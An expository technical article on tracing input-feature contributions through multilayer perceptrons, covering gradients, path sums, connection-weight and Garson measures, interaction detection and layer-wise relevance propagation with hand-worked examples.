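# Tracing how input features contribute through the layers of a multilayer perceptron

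## What does it mean to trace an output back to the inputs?

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a neural network that turns a list of numbers, called input features, into a prediction by passing them through a series of layers. An input feature might be a day's temperature or a student's last grade. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. MLPs are often used for tabular data, where each row is a case and each column is a feature.

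Tracing an output back to the inputs means giving each feature a score for its part in producing that output, which researchers call attribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define it narrowly as splitting a single prediction into one contribution per feature. They distinguish it from a model's interpretability, which they define as how far a person can predict, audit or modify the model's behaviour from its structure alone. A linear model hardly needs a tracing method because anyone can read its coefficients, whereas an MLP often has thousands of coefficients, none of which has a fixed meaning by itself.

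Such scores can help check a model. A network can do well in testing by relying on accidental patterns in the data, and *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) treats the search for such shortcuts as a key part of validation. Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* calls this behaviour "Clever Hans", after the horse that seemed to do sums but was picking up cues from its questioner. (The method in that title passes the output back through the layers and divides it among the neurons.) Scores also help in choosing features. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020), which presents a software package for analysing MLPs, notes that irrelevant inputs make a network more complex and can worsen its performance. Scientists often want to go further and learn about crops, rainfall or personality from a network that predicts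 them well.

### How the network computes its output

A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function to the total to produce its activation. Without the nonlinear function, the layers' weighted sums would combine into a single weighted sum, so a deep network could do no more than a linear model. A popular choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

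Matrices make this compact. Put the features in a column x, the weights of each hidden neuron in one row of a matrix W1, and the biases in a column b1. For a network with one hidden layer and one output,

h = ReLU(W1·x + b1)

y = W2·h + b2

where h holds the hidden activations and y is the output. Working through these lines from input to output is the forward pass. A deeper network repeats the first line with fresh matrices.

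Tracing is much easier if we treat each ReLU neuron as its weighted sum multiplied by a gate, as Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020) do in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*. The gate is 1 when the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. After training, the weights are the same for every input, but each input opens some gates and closes others. Only the weights that run through open gates contribute to that input's output.

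The gradient lists how fast the output changes as each feature changes while the others stay fixed. In a ReLU network, a small enough change to the input doesn't switch any gate on or off, unless the sum entering a gate is exactly zero. So near almost any input, the network behaves like a linear model whose coefficients are the entries of the gradient.

### A network small enough to work by hand

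Take two features, two hidden neurons and no biases:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 − h2

In matrix form, W1 has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and W2 is the single row (1, −1).

For the input A = (2, 1), the sums are 3 and 1. Both are positive, so h1 = 3, h2 = 1 and y = 2. Swapping the input values gives B = (1, 2), for which the sums are 3 and −1. ReLU turns the −1 into zero, so h1 = 3, h2 = 0 and y = 3.

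Around A both gates are open, and the output simplifies to (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, so x1 cancels out. Raising x1 from 2 to 2.1 increases both hidden activations by 0.1 and leaves y at 2. Around B the gate of h2 is closed, and y = x1 + x2. The gradient is therefore (0, 2) at A and (1, 1) at B, which means that x1 affects the output locally at B but not at A, even though the weights are the same.

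The zero in the gradient for x1 is correct only for small changes around A. If x1 decreases from its value at A while x2 stays at 1, y stays the same until x1 reaches 1. There the gate of h2 closes, and below that point y falls one for one with x1. So the network does use x1. For positive features, it computes x2 plus the smaller of x1 and x2, so raising x1 increases y only until x1 reaches x2.

The cancellation is easier to see path by path. A path is a chain of connections from one input to the output through one neuron in each layer. Its contribution is the value of the feature it starts from, multiplied by every weight and every gate along the way. The example network has four:

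| Path | Product of weights | Contribution at A | Contribution at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 → h1 → y | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| x1 → h2 → y | 1 × (−1) = −1 | −2 | 0 (gate closed) |
| x2 → h1 → y | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 | 2 |
| x2 → h2 → y | (−1) × (−1) = 1 | 1 | 0 (gate closed) |
| Sum | | 2 | 3 |

The columns add up to the outputs because, as Lakshminarayanan and Singh show, the output of any fully connected ReLU network without biases equals the sum of its path contributions. (Biases add further terms, which start from a constant rather than from a feature.) The gradient is also a sum over paths. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) write the derivative with respect to one feature as a sum over all the paths from that feature, where each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes of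 its nonlinear functions. For ReLU, those slopes are the gates. At A, the paths from x1 contribute 1 and −1, so the derivative with respect to x1 is zero.

A realistic network has too many paths to list. The number of paths is the number of inputs times the width of each hidden layer, so ten features and three hidden layers of 100 neurons already give ten million. Practical methods compute the sums over these paths by working through the matrices one layer at a time.

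### Three questions inside the word "influence"

Someone who asks how much x1 influences y in the example network might be asking about the wiring, meaning how strongly the weights connect x1 to y. The answer doesn't depend on the input, so it is the same for A and B. If we ignore sign, the two features have identical wiring here, because each has two paths to the output and the weights along every path multiply to 1 or −1. Measures that multiply the weight matrices together use only the weights.

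Or they might be asking about sensitivity, meaning how the output would change if the feature changed. For small changes, the gradient gives the answer, and for x1 it is 0 at A and 1 at B. Sensitivity is useful to anyone who wants to change the output, including an attacker looking for the smallest alteration that flips a classification.

Or they want to know the feature's contribution, meaning how much of this particular output it accounts for. They then need to divide up the output itself, which is 2 at A and 3 at B. Montavon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that detects cars. Sensitivity analysis answers "what makes this image more/less a car?", but the more basic question is what makes it a car at all.

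Ancona and colleagues give an example in which sensitivity and contribution rank two investments in opposite orders. A linear model predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The gradient is larger for the second, so an extra dollar would add more to the final capital there. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the final capital is $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first and $10,000 from the second. The first investment therefore ranks higher by contribution, and both rankings are valid. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) draws the same contrast for a linear classifier. Sensitivity depends only on the weight, while contribution is the weight multiplied by the feature's value, so a feature contributes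 only if it is present in the input and the model reacts to it.

The simplest way to get each feature's contribution in the example network is to add up the contributions of all paths that start from that feature. At A this gives 0 for x1 and 2 for x2. At B it gives 1 and 2, although the two features have equal gradients there. Each sum equals the feature's value times its gradient, a score known as gradient × input. Montavon and colleagues show that these scores add up exactly to the output for ReLU networks without biases.

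An exact split is still only one possible split. At A, the sensitivity of y to x1 is zero, but the contribution of x1 has no single right answer until someone decides what to compare it with. Setting x1 to zero, for example, gives a different output from setting it to its average. Sarpong and Commey say that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in language models, where the map of scores changes with the attribution question even when the model, prompt, generated text and attribution method stay fixed.

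### One prediction or the whole network

Local scores concern one prediction, and global scores concern the network as a whole. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, explain the distinction on a linear model, where the coefficient of a feature is its global effect and the coefficient times the feature's value is its local effect for one case. (The vocabulary varies. Ancona and colleagues use "global" for any score that measures a feature against a baseline, even when it concerns a single prediction.)

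In an MLP the gradient is local because it depends on which gates the input opens. People usually make it global by averaging it over many inputs, which *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) describes as standard in sensitivity analysis. Averaging over A and B gives 0.5 for x1 and 1.5 for x2. Averaging over a dataset where every input has x1 > x2 > 0 gives 0 for x1. So the average depends on the chosen inputs as well as the network.

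Positive and negative gradients can also cancel when averaged, which hides a feature's importance. Pizarroso and colleagues trained a small MLP on artificial data in which the target was the square of one feature, minus half of another, plus a little noise. They also gave the network a third feature unrelated to the target. The mean gradient for the squared feature was near zero, about the same as for the unrelated one, but its gradients had a standard deviation of about 2, compared with about 0.03 for the unrelated feature. Selecting features by the mean alone would have discarded the most important input. The package therefore also reports the standard deviation and the root mean square of the gradients, in which positive and negative values cannot cancel.

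Their example with real data shows the same pattern. They trained an MLP on records from 2007 to 2012 to predict daily electricity demand in Madrid from the mean temperature and a measure of the degree to which the day counted as a working day. The gradient for temperature, plotted over two years, is negative in winter and positive in summer. A warmer day lowers predicted demand when people are heating their homes and raises it when they are running air conditioning. A single signed score for temperature would combine two effects that the network had learned separately.

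### The network and the world

In the Madrid result, the gradients show only that this trained network lowers its output when the temperature input rises on a cold day. The result is easy to believe as a fact about Madrid mostly because everybody already knows about heaters and air conditioners.

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that the field often confuses auditing a model with learning about the phenomenon behind the data. Their running example uses records from Portuguese schools. A linear model with one feature predicts 0.77 more points in mathematics for each extra point in Portuguese (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91). If the model's assumptions hold, a researcher can read that coefficient as the strength of an association among students. A three-layer ReLU network with all the available features cuts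 the squared error on test data from 16.0 to 8.9, but the researcher can no longer interpret individual weights this way, because a high value of one weight in the first layer may have a positive, neutral or negative effect on the predicted grade, depending on the rest of the network.

Freiesleben and colleagues do think that scientists can learn about the world from such a network, by analyzing the model as a whole with methods designed for the purpose. A faithful trace alone is not enough for this. If two features rise and fall together in the data, a network can rely on one, ignore the other and predict just as well. A score of zero for the ignored feature is then correct about the network but misleading about the students.

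Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods measure associations, which can be interpreted as causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state these assumptions. For example, entering a higher Portuguese grade into the network may well raise the mathematics grade it predicts, but finding out whether extra Portuguese lessons would raise students' mathematics grades requires evidence about the students themselves.

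## What can be learned from the weights alone?

The influence determined by the weights alone is the easiest kind to measure. Multiplying the trained weight matrices together gives one global score per feature, without any data or forward passes.

### Multiplying the weight matrices

Multiplying the weights along each path from a feature to the output and adding up the products gives the feature's signed cumulative weight product. This is better known as connection weights, the name used by Olden, Joy and Death (2004) in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance in artificial neural networks*.

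Multiplying the weight matrices does the adding. With one hidden layer, the scores are W2·W1, and each further layer multiplies this by another matrix on the left. Koenen and Wright give an equivalent calculation that works backwards one layer at a time. The output starts with a score of 1, and each neuron's score is the sum of the scores of the neurons it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight. In the example network, h1 has a score of 1 and h2 has a score of −1. The score for x1 is then 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, and the score for x2 is 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2, so the signed product is (0, 2).

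The absolute cumulative weight product drops every minus sign before multiplying, so the scores are |W2|·|W1|. In the example network, every weight has size 1 and each feature has two paths, so the scores are (2, 2).

The two measures differ for x1 because its paths have opposite signs. The signed product adds 1 and −1 and gets zero, although the network does use x1. The absolute product adds 1 and 1, so it can't show whether a feature's paths oppose or reinforce each other. *Variable importance using connection weights*, part of the documentation for the R package NeuralNetTools, describes the cancellation as an advantage of the signed version. In the example network, it is an advantage at A, where both gates are open, the two paths from x1 cancel, and the gradient is also (0, 2). At B, the gate of h2 is closed, so nothing cancels the path through h1, and the gradient is (1, 1).

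Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke (2020), in *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks*, show that in a network without nonlinear functions, the signed product exactly equals the coefficients of the linear model that the network computes. They then apply the same formula to hidden neurons with a logistic function, where it is only an approximation. For a ReLU network, the signed product is the gradient that the network would have if every ReLU were active.

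Koenen and Wright also describe a local version, which multiplies each score by the feature's value. At A this gives 0 and 2, which add up to the correct output. At B it gives 0 and 4, which add up to more than the correct output of 3.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How and what to learn*, use the signed sums to analyze image classifiers, plotting the sum for each pixel as a heat map they call a radiograph. They argue that when the activation function never decreases, the sign of the sum indicates whether an input pushes the output up or down. This is true of a single path but can fail for the sum over paths. The example network uses ReLU, which never decreases, and its sum for x1 is zero, yet raising x1 from its value at B raises the output.

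One of their own experiments also shows how much the sums leave out. They trained networks with 200 hidden neurons to distinguish three images of the same circle, in the same place, at brightness 1, 2 and 3. The network with linear neurons, whose computation is fully described by the signed product, misclassified the middle image. The network that used the S-shaped function tanh reached the training target for all three. The improvement came from the nonlinear function, which the signed product omits.

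### Garson's algorithm and its versions

G. David Garson published the best-known measure based on absolute weights in 1991. It turns the scores into percentages, and it does so in a way that matters. For a network with one hidden layer, write w_ij for the weight from feature i to hidden neuron j, and v_j for that neuron's outgoing weight. Garson's original formula first gives each feature a share of each hidden neuron:

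share_ij = |w_ij| / (sum of |w_kj| over all features k)

It then multiplies each share by |v_j|, adds the results over the hidden neurons, and scales the totals so they sum to 100%.

Many researchers use a different formula under the same name. Mendez and colleagues multiply each incoming weight by the neuron's outgoing weight before dividing by the neuron's total. The outgoing weight is then in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization*, a biochemistry article, writes out this version and simplifies it until only the incoming weights remain. A hidden neuron with an outgoing weight of 0.001 therefore counts as much as one with an outgoing weight of 1, which is hard to defend in a measure of influence on the output.

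Garson's algorithm has other variants. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) describes it as the product of the matrices of absolute weights, with no division inside each neuron. The formula in *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality* (2026) has no separate outgoing weight and divides absolute weights by a term made from their squares. The `garson` function in the R package NeuralNetTools follows a 1995 restatement by Goh and accepts only one hidden layer, while *Survival prediction models since liver transplantation* extends the algorithm to two. The percentages in a study that reports "Garson's algorithm" are therefore hard to interpret without the formula. *Interpretable Artificial Neural Network Models for Predicting Anti-Adalimumab Immune Complex* (2025), for example, reports it for a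 classifier of patients with Crohn's disease.

The division inside each neuron also causes a problem. If all of a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and its bias are divided by 3 and its outgoing weight is multiplied by 3, the network computes the same function. The larger outgoing weight makes up for the smaller activation, so a measure of the network's behaviour shouldn't change.

Suppose that two hidden neurons have incoming weights (3, 1) and (1, 3), and that both outgoing weights are 1. Under Garson's original formula, each feature has a share of 0.75 in one neuron and 0.25 in the other, so each gets 50% overall. Rescaling the first neuron by 3 changes its incoming weights to (1, 1/3) and its outgoing weight to 3. Its shares are still 0.75 and 0.25, but the formula multiplies them by 3. The features then total 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 = 2.5 and 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 = 1.5, or 62.5% and 37.5%. Rescaling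 the second neuron instead would give the second feature the larger percentage.

| Measure | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Signed product | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| Absolute product | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |
| Garson, outgoing weight kept | 50% / 50% | 62.5% / 37.5% |
| Garson, outgoing weight cancelled | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |

The plain products pass because the 3 and the 1/3 lie on the same path and multiply to 1. The version in which the outgoing weight cancels also passes, but only because that weight has no effect on its result.

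### A ceiling on sensitivity

Without the normalisation, the absolute product has a precise meaning. Tsang and colleagues prove that it is an upper bound on the size of the gradient. They state the result for hidden neurons, and the same argument works for input features:

1. Start from the derivative as a sum over paths, each contributing its weights times its slopes.
2. The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so removing all the minus signs can only increase the total.
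3. The slope of ReLU is 0 or 1, and the slopes of tanh and the logistic function never exceed 1. Leaving the slopes out can therefore only increase the total again.
4. What remains is the sum of absolute weight products over all paths, which is the absolute cumulative weight product.

ReLU has no slope at exactly zero, so the proof replaces it with a sequence of smooth functions that approach ReLU. The bound holds at every input, so it covers large changes as well as small ones. If a feature changes by 5 and its absolute product is 2, the output can't change by more than 10.

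In the example network, the bound is 2 for both features. The derivative with respect to x2 reaches 2 at A, but the derivative with respect to x1 never exceeds 1 in size. It is 1 when only h1 is active, −1 when only h2 is active, and 0 when both or neither are active. The two paths from x1 have opposite signs, so they cancel when both units are active.

This makes the absolute product useful mainly when it is small. If the score is zero, the output can't depend on the feature, because every path from the feature contains a zero weight. The same isn't true of the signed product, as x1 shows. A large absolute score doesn't establish that the network uses the feature much, since the true sensitivity may be far below the bound. The bound is less informative in deeper networks, because it adds up more paths that may cancel or never be active together, and because long products of non-negative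 matrices tend to rank the features the same way for every output.

### Finding features that act together

Tsang and colleagues focused more on finding interactions than on scoring single features. Two features interact when their joint effect can't be written as a function of one plus a function of the other. In the example network, x1 and x2 interact because the term "the smaller of x1 and x2" is not such a sum.

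Their method, Neural Interaction Detection, starts from the fact that features can interact only if they meet at some hidden neuron. If every neuron in the last hidden layer depended on only one of two features, the output would simply add up separate functions of each. The method looks for these meetings in the first hidden layer and scores each one by multiplying two numbers:

interaction strength at a neuron = (absolute weight product from the neuron to the output) × (smallest absolute incoming weight among the features in question)

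The absolute product measures how strongly the neuron can affect the output. The smallest incoming weight is used because a feature that barely reaches the neuron can't interact much there, however large the other weights are. To support this choice, Tsang and colleagues approximate ReLU(a1·x1 + a2·x2) by the best-fitting quadratic on a square around zero. The coefficient of x1·x2 is almost proportional to the smaller of |a1| and |a2|, with a factor that varies by less than 20%. In their experiments, the minimum also recovered more true interactions than five other averages.

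The method scores a pair of features by adding up the strengths over all first-layer neurons. Larger groups are too numerous to check one by one, so at each neuron it sorts the features by weight and considers only the top two, the top three and so on. With ten features, that means nine candidate groups per neuron instead of about a thousand.

The pairwise version of Neural Interaction Detection averaged an AUC of 0.92 on ten artificial functions of ten features, where the true interactions were known. AUC is the chance that a true interaction ranks above a false one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The networks had four hidden layers and a penalty on large weights, which suppresses unneeded paths. Additive Groves, a much slower method that compares tree-based models with and without each interaction, averaged 0.87, and three other statistical methods scored between 0.70 and 0.76. In a larger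 test with 1,000 features and 950 true pairs, Neural Interaction Detection reached 0.984.

Scores varied by function. On one function, a standard MLP scored 0.98, which raised the overall average a good deal, while a modified MLP scored only 0.70. The modified MLP had extra small networks that each took a single feature as input. Tsang and colleagues added these networks to absorb single-feature effects, which helped on two other functions, but here they also absorbed part of a real three-way interaction. The method also tends to report three linked pairs, as in x1·x2 + x1·x3 + x2·x3, as one three-way interaction, and correlated features can produce false interactions or obscure real ones.

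These tests check whether the whole procedure, including training, recovers interactions in the data. They don't show that the weights determine which interactions a given network computes. Tsang and colleagues give a counterexample themselves. With weights of 1, it is

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2)

This always equals x1 + x2, so the inputs don't interact. Yet its weights have the same absolute values as the example network's, and the method gives both networks an interaction strength of 2. They call such exact cancellation highly unlikely in practice, since training leaves random differences between weights. But approximate cancellation would still give a weak interaction a strong score.

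The signed product also gives the wrong coefficients for the counterexample, (2, 2) instead of the true (1, 1). It adds the paths through the two hidden neurons as if both were active at the same time, but they never are.

### The case for connection weights

The usual argument for preferring the signed product to Garson's algorithm is a 2004 comparison by Olden and colleagues. They simulated data with relationships they had defined, trained networks on the data, and compared each method's ranking of the variables with the true ranking. A 2003 article in *Ecological Modelling* had compared eight methods, but on real data, where nobody knows the true importance of each variable.

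The connection weights method had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking. The other methods ranged from 0.28 to 0.74, and Garson's algorithm, the one ecologists used most, did worst. Only the connection weights method consistently ranked all the variables correctly. The others identified the first few important variables or none.

This is a large difference, but it depends on the relationships in the simulation. If they were close to linear, the signed product had a head start, because it is exact for linear networks. Effects that change direction would favour the absolute product. Consider a network that computes the size of x1 and adds a small effect of a positive feature x2:

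y = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(−x1) + ReLU(0.1·x2)

The signed product is (0, 0.1), which ranks x2 first. The absolute product is (2, 0.1), which ranks x1 first, and this is the correct order if both features vary over similar ranges. Temperature in the Madrid electricity example has an effect of this shape. A simulation with many such effects could well reverse the 2004 ranking.

Later work hasn't settled the matter. Mendez and colleagues compared connection weights with the coefficients of partial least squares, a standard linear method, on data about small molecules in blood and other samples. Both methods identified similar sets of significant molecules. This is reassuring if the underlying relationships are roughly linear, but agreement with a linear method can't show that the signed product handles nonlinear ones. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk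 factors* (2024) also uses connection weights, because they keep the sign and work with several layers, but notes that no method for measuring importance in neural networks is a gold standard.

### Units, retraining and closed gates

Weights depend on the units of the features. Suppose x1 in the example network is a length in centimetres and someone switches to millimetres. Its values become ten times larger, so the network gives the same outputs if its weights for x1 become ten times smaller. The absolute product then changes from (2, 2) to (0.2, 2), and Garson's percentages change from 50/50 to about 9/91, even though the lengths and predictions are the same.

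The usual precaution is to put all features on a common scale before training, for instance by dividing each by its standard deviation. A weight then describes the effect of a typical variation in the feature. This makes the scores comparable, but they also depend on how much each feature varied in the training data. *Normalization Influence* proposes including the scaling factors in the analysis of the weight matrices to estimate each feature's actual contribution more precisely.

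Retraining is a harder problem, since training usually starts from random weights, and two runs can end in different weights that predict equally well. Add a third hidden neuron to the example network, h3 = ReLU(−3·x1 − x2), with an outgoing weight of 1. If the features are always positive, this neuron is never active, and the output is the same as before for every possible case. The scores are not:

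| Network | Signed product | Absolute product |
|---|---|---|
| Example network | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| With the inactive neuron | (−3, 1) | (5, 3) |

Measured by the signed product, x1 has gone from irrelevant to the more important feature, and its effect is negative, although the network never shows this effect on positive inputs. Training does not push such a neuron's weights towards zero unless it penalises large weights, and even then the penalty acts gradually.

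For this reason, a single trained network is weak evidence for a ranking. NeuralNetTools' documentation advises against comparing connection weights between different models. Mendez and colleagues retrain the network on random resamples of the data, typically 100 times, and report 95% confidence intervals for each feature's score. *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks* cites Olden and Jackson's 2002 randomisation test of whether a feature's contribution is statistically significant. Both procedures reveal unstable scores, but they would not correct an error that every retrained network shares, such as the cancellation of a U-shaped effect.

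Such errors come from leaving out the gates. Koenen and Wright state that connection weights ignore all biases and activation functions, and a bias alone can make a score meaningless. For example, if x1 ranges from 0 to 10, a hidden neuron that computes ReLU(x1 − 100) always outputs 0, but the weight product still counts the path through it in full.

The weights alone don't determine a layer's gates. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, points out that the only general way to find the gates of a standard layer is to run the input through it and see which neurons come out positive. He calls this circular, because explaining the layer's output then requires computing it first. In *Neural Gaussian Mirror for Controlled Feature Selection in Neural Networks*, Xing, Gui and colleagues (2020) show that the gradient differs from the signed product of the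 weight matrices only by a matrix of slopes inserted after each layer.

### Attempts to make weight scores more reliable

Xing and colleagues keep the signed product but add a way of estimating how often it selects irrelevant features. Their method, Neural Gaussian Mirrors, replaces each feature with two noisy copies. One copy is the feature plus some random noise, and the other is the feature minus the same noise. The method sets the amount of noise so that the two copies depend on each other as little as possible once the other features are known. It then trains an MLP on the copies and computes the signed product for each, L⁺ and L⁻. The score of the feature is

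M = |L⁺ + L⁻| − |L⁺ − L⁻|

If the feature matters, the network should give both copies similar weights, because averaging them removes the noise. For example, if L⁺ = 0.9 and L⁻ = 0.7, then M = 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4. If the feature is irrelevant, the products L⁺ and L⁻ arise by chance during training and are as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign. If L⁺ = 0.2 and L⁻ = −0.1, then M = 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2.

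The scores of irrelevant features should lie symmetrically around zero, so we can estimate how many of them score above a threshold by counting the features that score equally far below zero. If 40 features score above the threshold and 4 score below its negative, about 4 of the 40 are probably irrelevant, an estimated false discovery rate of 10%. The method picks the lowest threshold that keeps the estimated rate within a chosen limit.

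The proof of symmetry covers linear models fitted by least squares, and the evidence for neural networks comes from simulations. With 2,000 features, a cubic relationship and a 10% limit on the false discovery rate, one version of the method found 79% of the relevant features with a false discovery rate of 7.6%. DeepPINK, a rival method that pairs each feature with an artificial "knockoff", found 32% with a false discovery rate of 14.9%.

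The false discovery rate sometimes exceeded the limit. On a linear problem with 2,000 strongly correlated features, the version that mirrors all features at once had a rate of 33%, above the limit of 10%. Xing and colleagues also used genetic data from 292 tomato plants, with simulated outcomes and a limit of 20%. With 2,000 genetic markers, the two versions they tested had rates of about 30% and 35%. DeepPINK exceeded the limit by less, at 24%, but found only 45% of the relevant markers, compared with 86% for the better mirror version.

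All of these simulated outcomes rise steadily with a weighted sum of the features, which suits a signed product. If a feature had a U-shaped effect, both of its copies could have signed products near zero, and the method would then miss the feature. The error control would not prevent this, because it only limits false selections.

Another remedy adds a layer in front of the network in which each feature feeds its own ReLU neuron, and takes the trained weight of that connection as the feature's importance. This avoids adding up paths, but the rescaling problem returns. Multiplying that weight by 10 and dividing the weights leaving the neuron by 10 makes the importance ten times larger without changing the function. The score can therefore reflect how training happened to distribute scale between the two layers. The ReLU also cuts off negative values (or positive ones, if the weight is negative),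 so features need to be non-negative to pass through intact.

Sharkey proposes replacing the ReLU layers with bilinear ones, whose weights do determine their behaviour without any reference to gates. A bilinear layer computes two weighted sums for each neuron and multiplies them. With the weighted sums of the example network, the result is

(x1 + x2) × (x1 − x2) = x1² − x2²

Anyone can read the coefficient of every product of features from the weights, and those coefficients hold for all inputs. Here the two x1·x2 terms cancel for every input, unlike the cancellation in the signed product, which holds only for some. Sharkey cites evidence that such layers perform at least as well per parameter as standard ones in language models of about 120 million parameters. This doesn't help someone who needs to explain a ReLU network that is already trained.

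Recent work on language models still tries to explain the weights, but now uses data to do so. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, each the product of two vectors. They train the pieces so that only a few are necessary for any one input, and so that removing unnecessary pieces preserves the model's output even when an adversary chooses which ones to remove. To study how pieces interact in the model's attention layers, which move information between words, they use both a static measure and one that depends on the data. Finding the pieces requires running many inputs through the model, because a weight that is essential for one input may have no effect on another.

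## How does layer-wise relevance propagation divide an output among the inputs?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) combines the weights with the activations from a forward pass, so it accounts for the gates that weight products leave out. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP to explain individual decisions of image classifiers, but it works for any layered network. LRP passes the output back through the layers, and the amount that a neuron or feature receives is its relevance.

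### From the output back to the inputs

The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the input through the network and store every activation.
2. Choose an output and set its relevance to its value. In a classifier, this is usually the score for one class before the network converts its scores into probabilities.
3. Divide that relevance among the neurons that feed the output, using a propagation rule.
4. Give each neuron the sum of everything it receives from the layer above, and divide this sum among the neurons below it in the same way.
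5. Continue until the relevance reaches the input features.

The backward part takes about as much computation as a gradient.

Bach and colleagues call the relevance that passes along one connection a message. They require the messages leaving a neuron to add up to that neuron's relevance, so every layer has the same total relevance, equal to the chosen output. This property is called conservation. They don't prescribe how to compute the messages, and they point out that different algorithms can meet the requirements but still give different scores.

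The basic rule, LRP-0, divides relevance in proportion to what each neuron contributed during the forward pass. A neuron j with activation a_j contributes a_j·w_jk to neuron k, where w_jk is the weight between them. Write z_k for the whole sum that enters neuron k, including its bias. Then

R_j = sum over all k of (a_j·w_jk / z_k) × R_k

For input A of the example network, h1 = 3, h2 = 1 and y = 2, so the output starts with a relevance of 2. The contributions to y are 3 from h1 and −1 from h2. These are 150% and −50% of their sum, so h1 gets a relevance of 3 and h2 gets −1.

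The features x1 and x2 contribute 2 and 1 to h1, so they receive 2 and 1 from it. They contribute 2 and −1 to h2, which has a relevance of −1, so they receive −2 and 1 from it. The totals are 0 for x1 and 2 for x2. The four messages that reach the features (2, −2, 1 and 1) are the contributions of the four paths at A.

### Why LRP-0 equals gradient × input

The scores (0, 2) are also the gradient × input scores at A. This is true of every ReLU network, as Koenen and Wright note. The proof works backwards and shows that each neuron's relevance equals its activation times the derivative of the output with respect to that activation:

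1. At the output, the relevance is y, and the derivative of y with respect to itself is 1.
2. Suppose the claim holds for every neuron k in some layer, so that R_k = a_k·d_k, where d_k is the derivative of y with respect to a_k.
3. For a ReLU neuron, a_k equals z_k times its gate g_k. Putting this into the LRP-0 formula cancels z_k and leaves R_j = a_j × (sum over all k of w_jk·g_k·d_k).
4. By the chain rule, the sum in brackets is the derivative of y with respect to a_j. The claim therefore holds for the layer below too, and eventually for the input features.

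The cancellation in step 3 works only if the denominator includes the bias. Sarpong and Commey list a related result for networks without biases, linking gradient × input to LRP-ε, a variant of LRP-0.

The two methods can differ widely with other nonlinear functions. For example, a single tanh neuron with an input of 5 and a weight of 1 has an output of almost exactly 1. Because tanh is nearly flat at 5, gradient × input gives the input a score of only about 0.001, while LRP-0 assigns it the whole output, a score of almost 1.

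In a ReLU network, then, LRP-0 gives no new scores for the features, although it does assign relevance to the hidden neurons. It also shares the gradient's weaknesses. In deep networks, the gradient can change abruptly between similar inputs, a problem called shattered gradients, and this makes the scores noisy. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Samek, Arras and colleagues) recommends LRP-0 only for simple functions, such as the very top layers of a network.

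### What biases absorb

A bias contributes to the sum that enters a neuron, so it receives relevance too, but it has nothing below it to pass the relevance to. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) outputs 1 at the input (1, 1). Each feature contributes 1 and the bias contributes −1, and LRP-0 assigns them these same amounts as relevance. The three amounts add up to the output, but the two features alone add up to 2, so conservation holds only if we count the relevance of the biases.

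There are other ways to handle a bias. One is to leave it out of the denominator, so that the features share the whole output. Another is to divide it equally among the features, as Bach and colleagues do in an example with a linear classifier. For the same neuron at the input (1.5, 0.5), where the output is again 1, the three treatments give different scores:

| Treatment of the bias | x1 | x2 | Bias |
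|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in the denominator | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Left out of the denominator | 0.75 | 0.25 | none |
| Divided equally between the features | 1 | 0 | none |

The last two restore conservation among the features, but neither matches gradient × input. Whether x2 contributes anything at all depends on the treatment.

Leaving the bias out of the denominator can also produce extreme scores. The neuron ReLU(x1 − x2 + 1) outputs 1.01 at the input (2, 1.99). Without the bias, the contributions sum to only 0.01, so dividing by this sum gives x1 a score of 202 and x2 a score of about −201. With the bias included, the scores are 2 and −1.99, and the bias receives 1.

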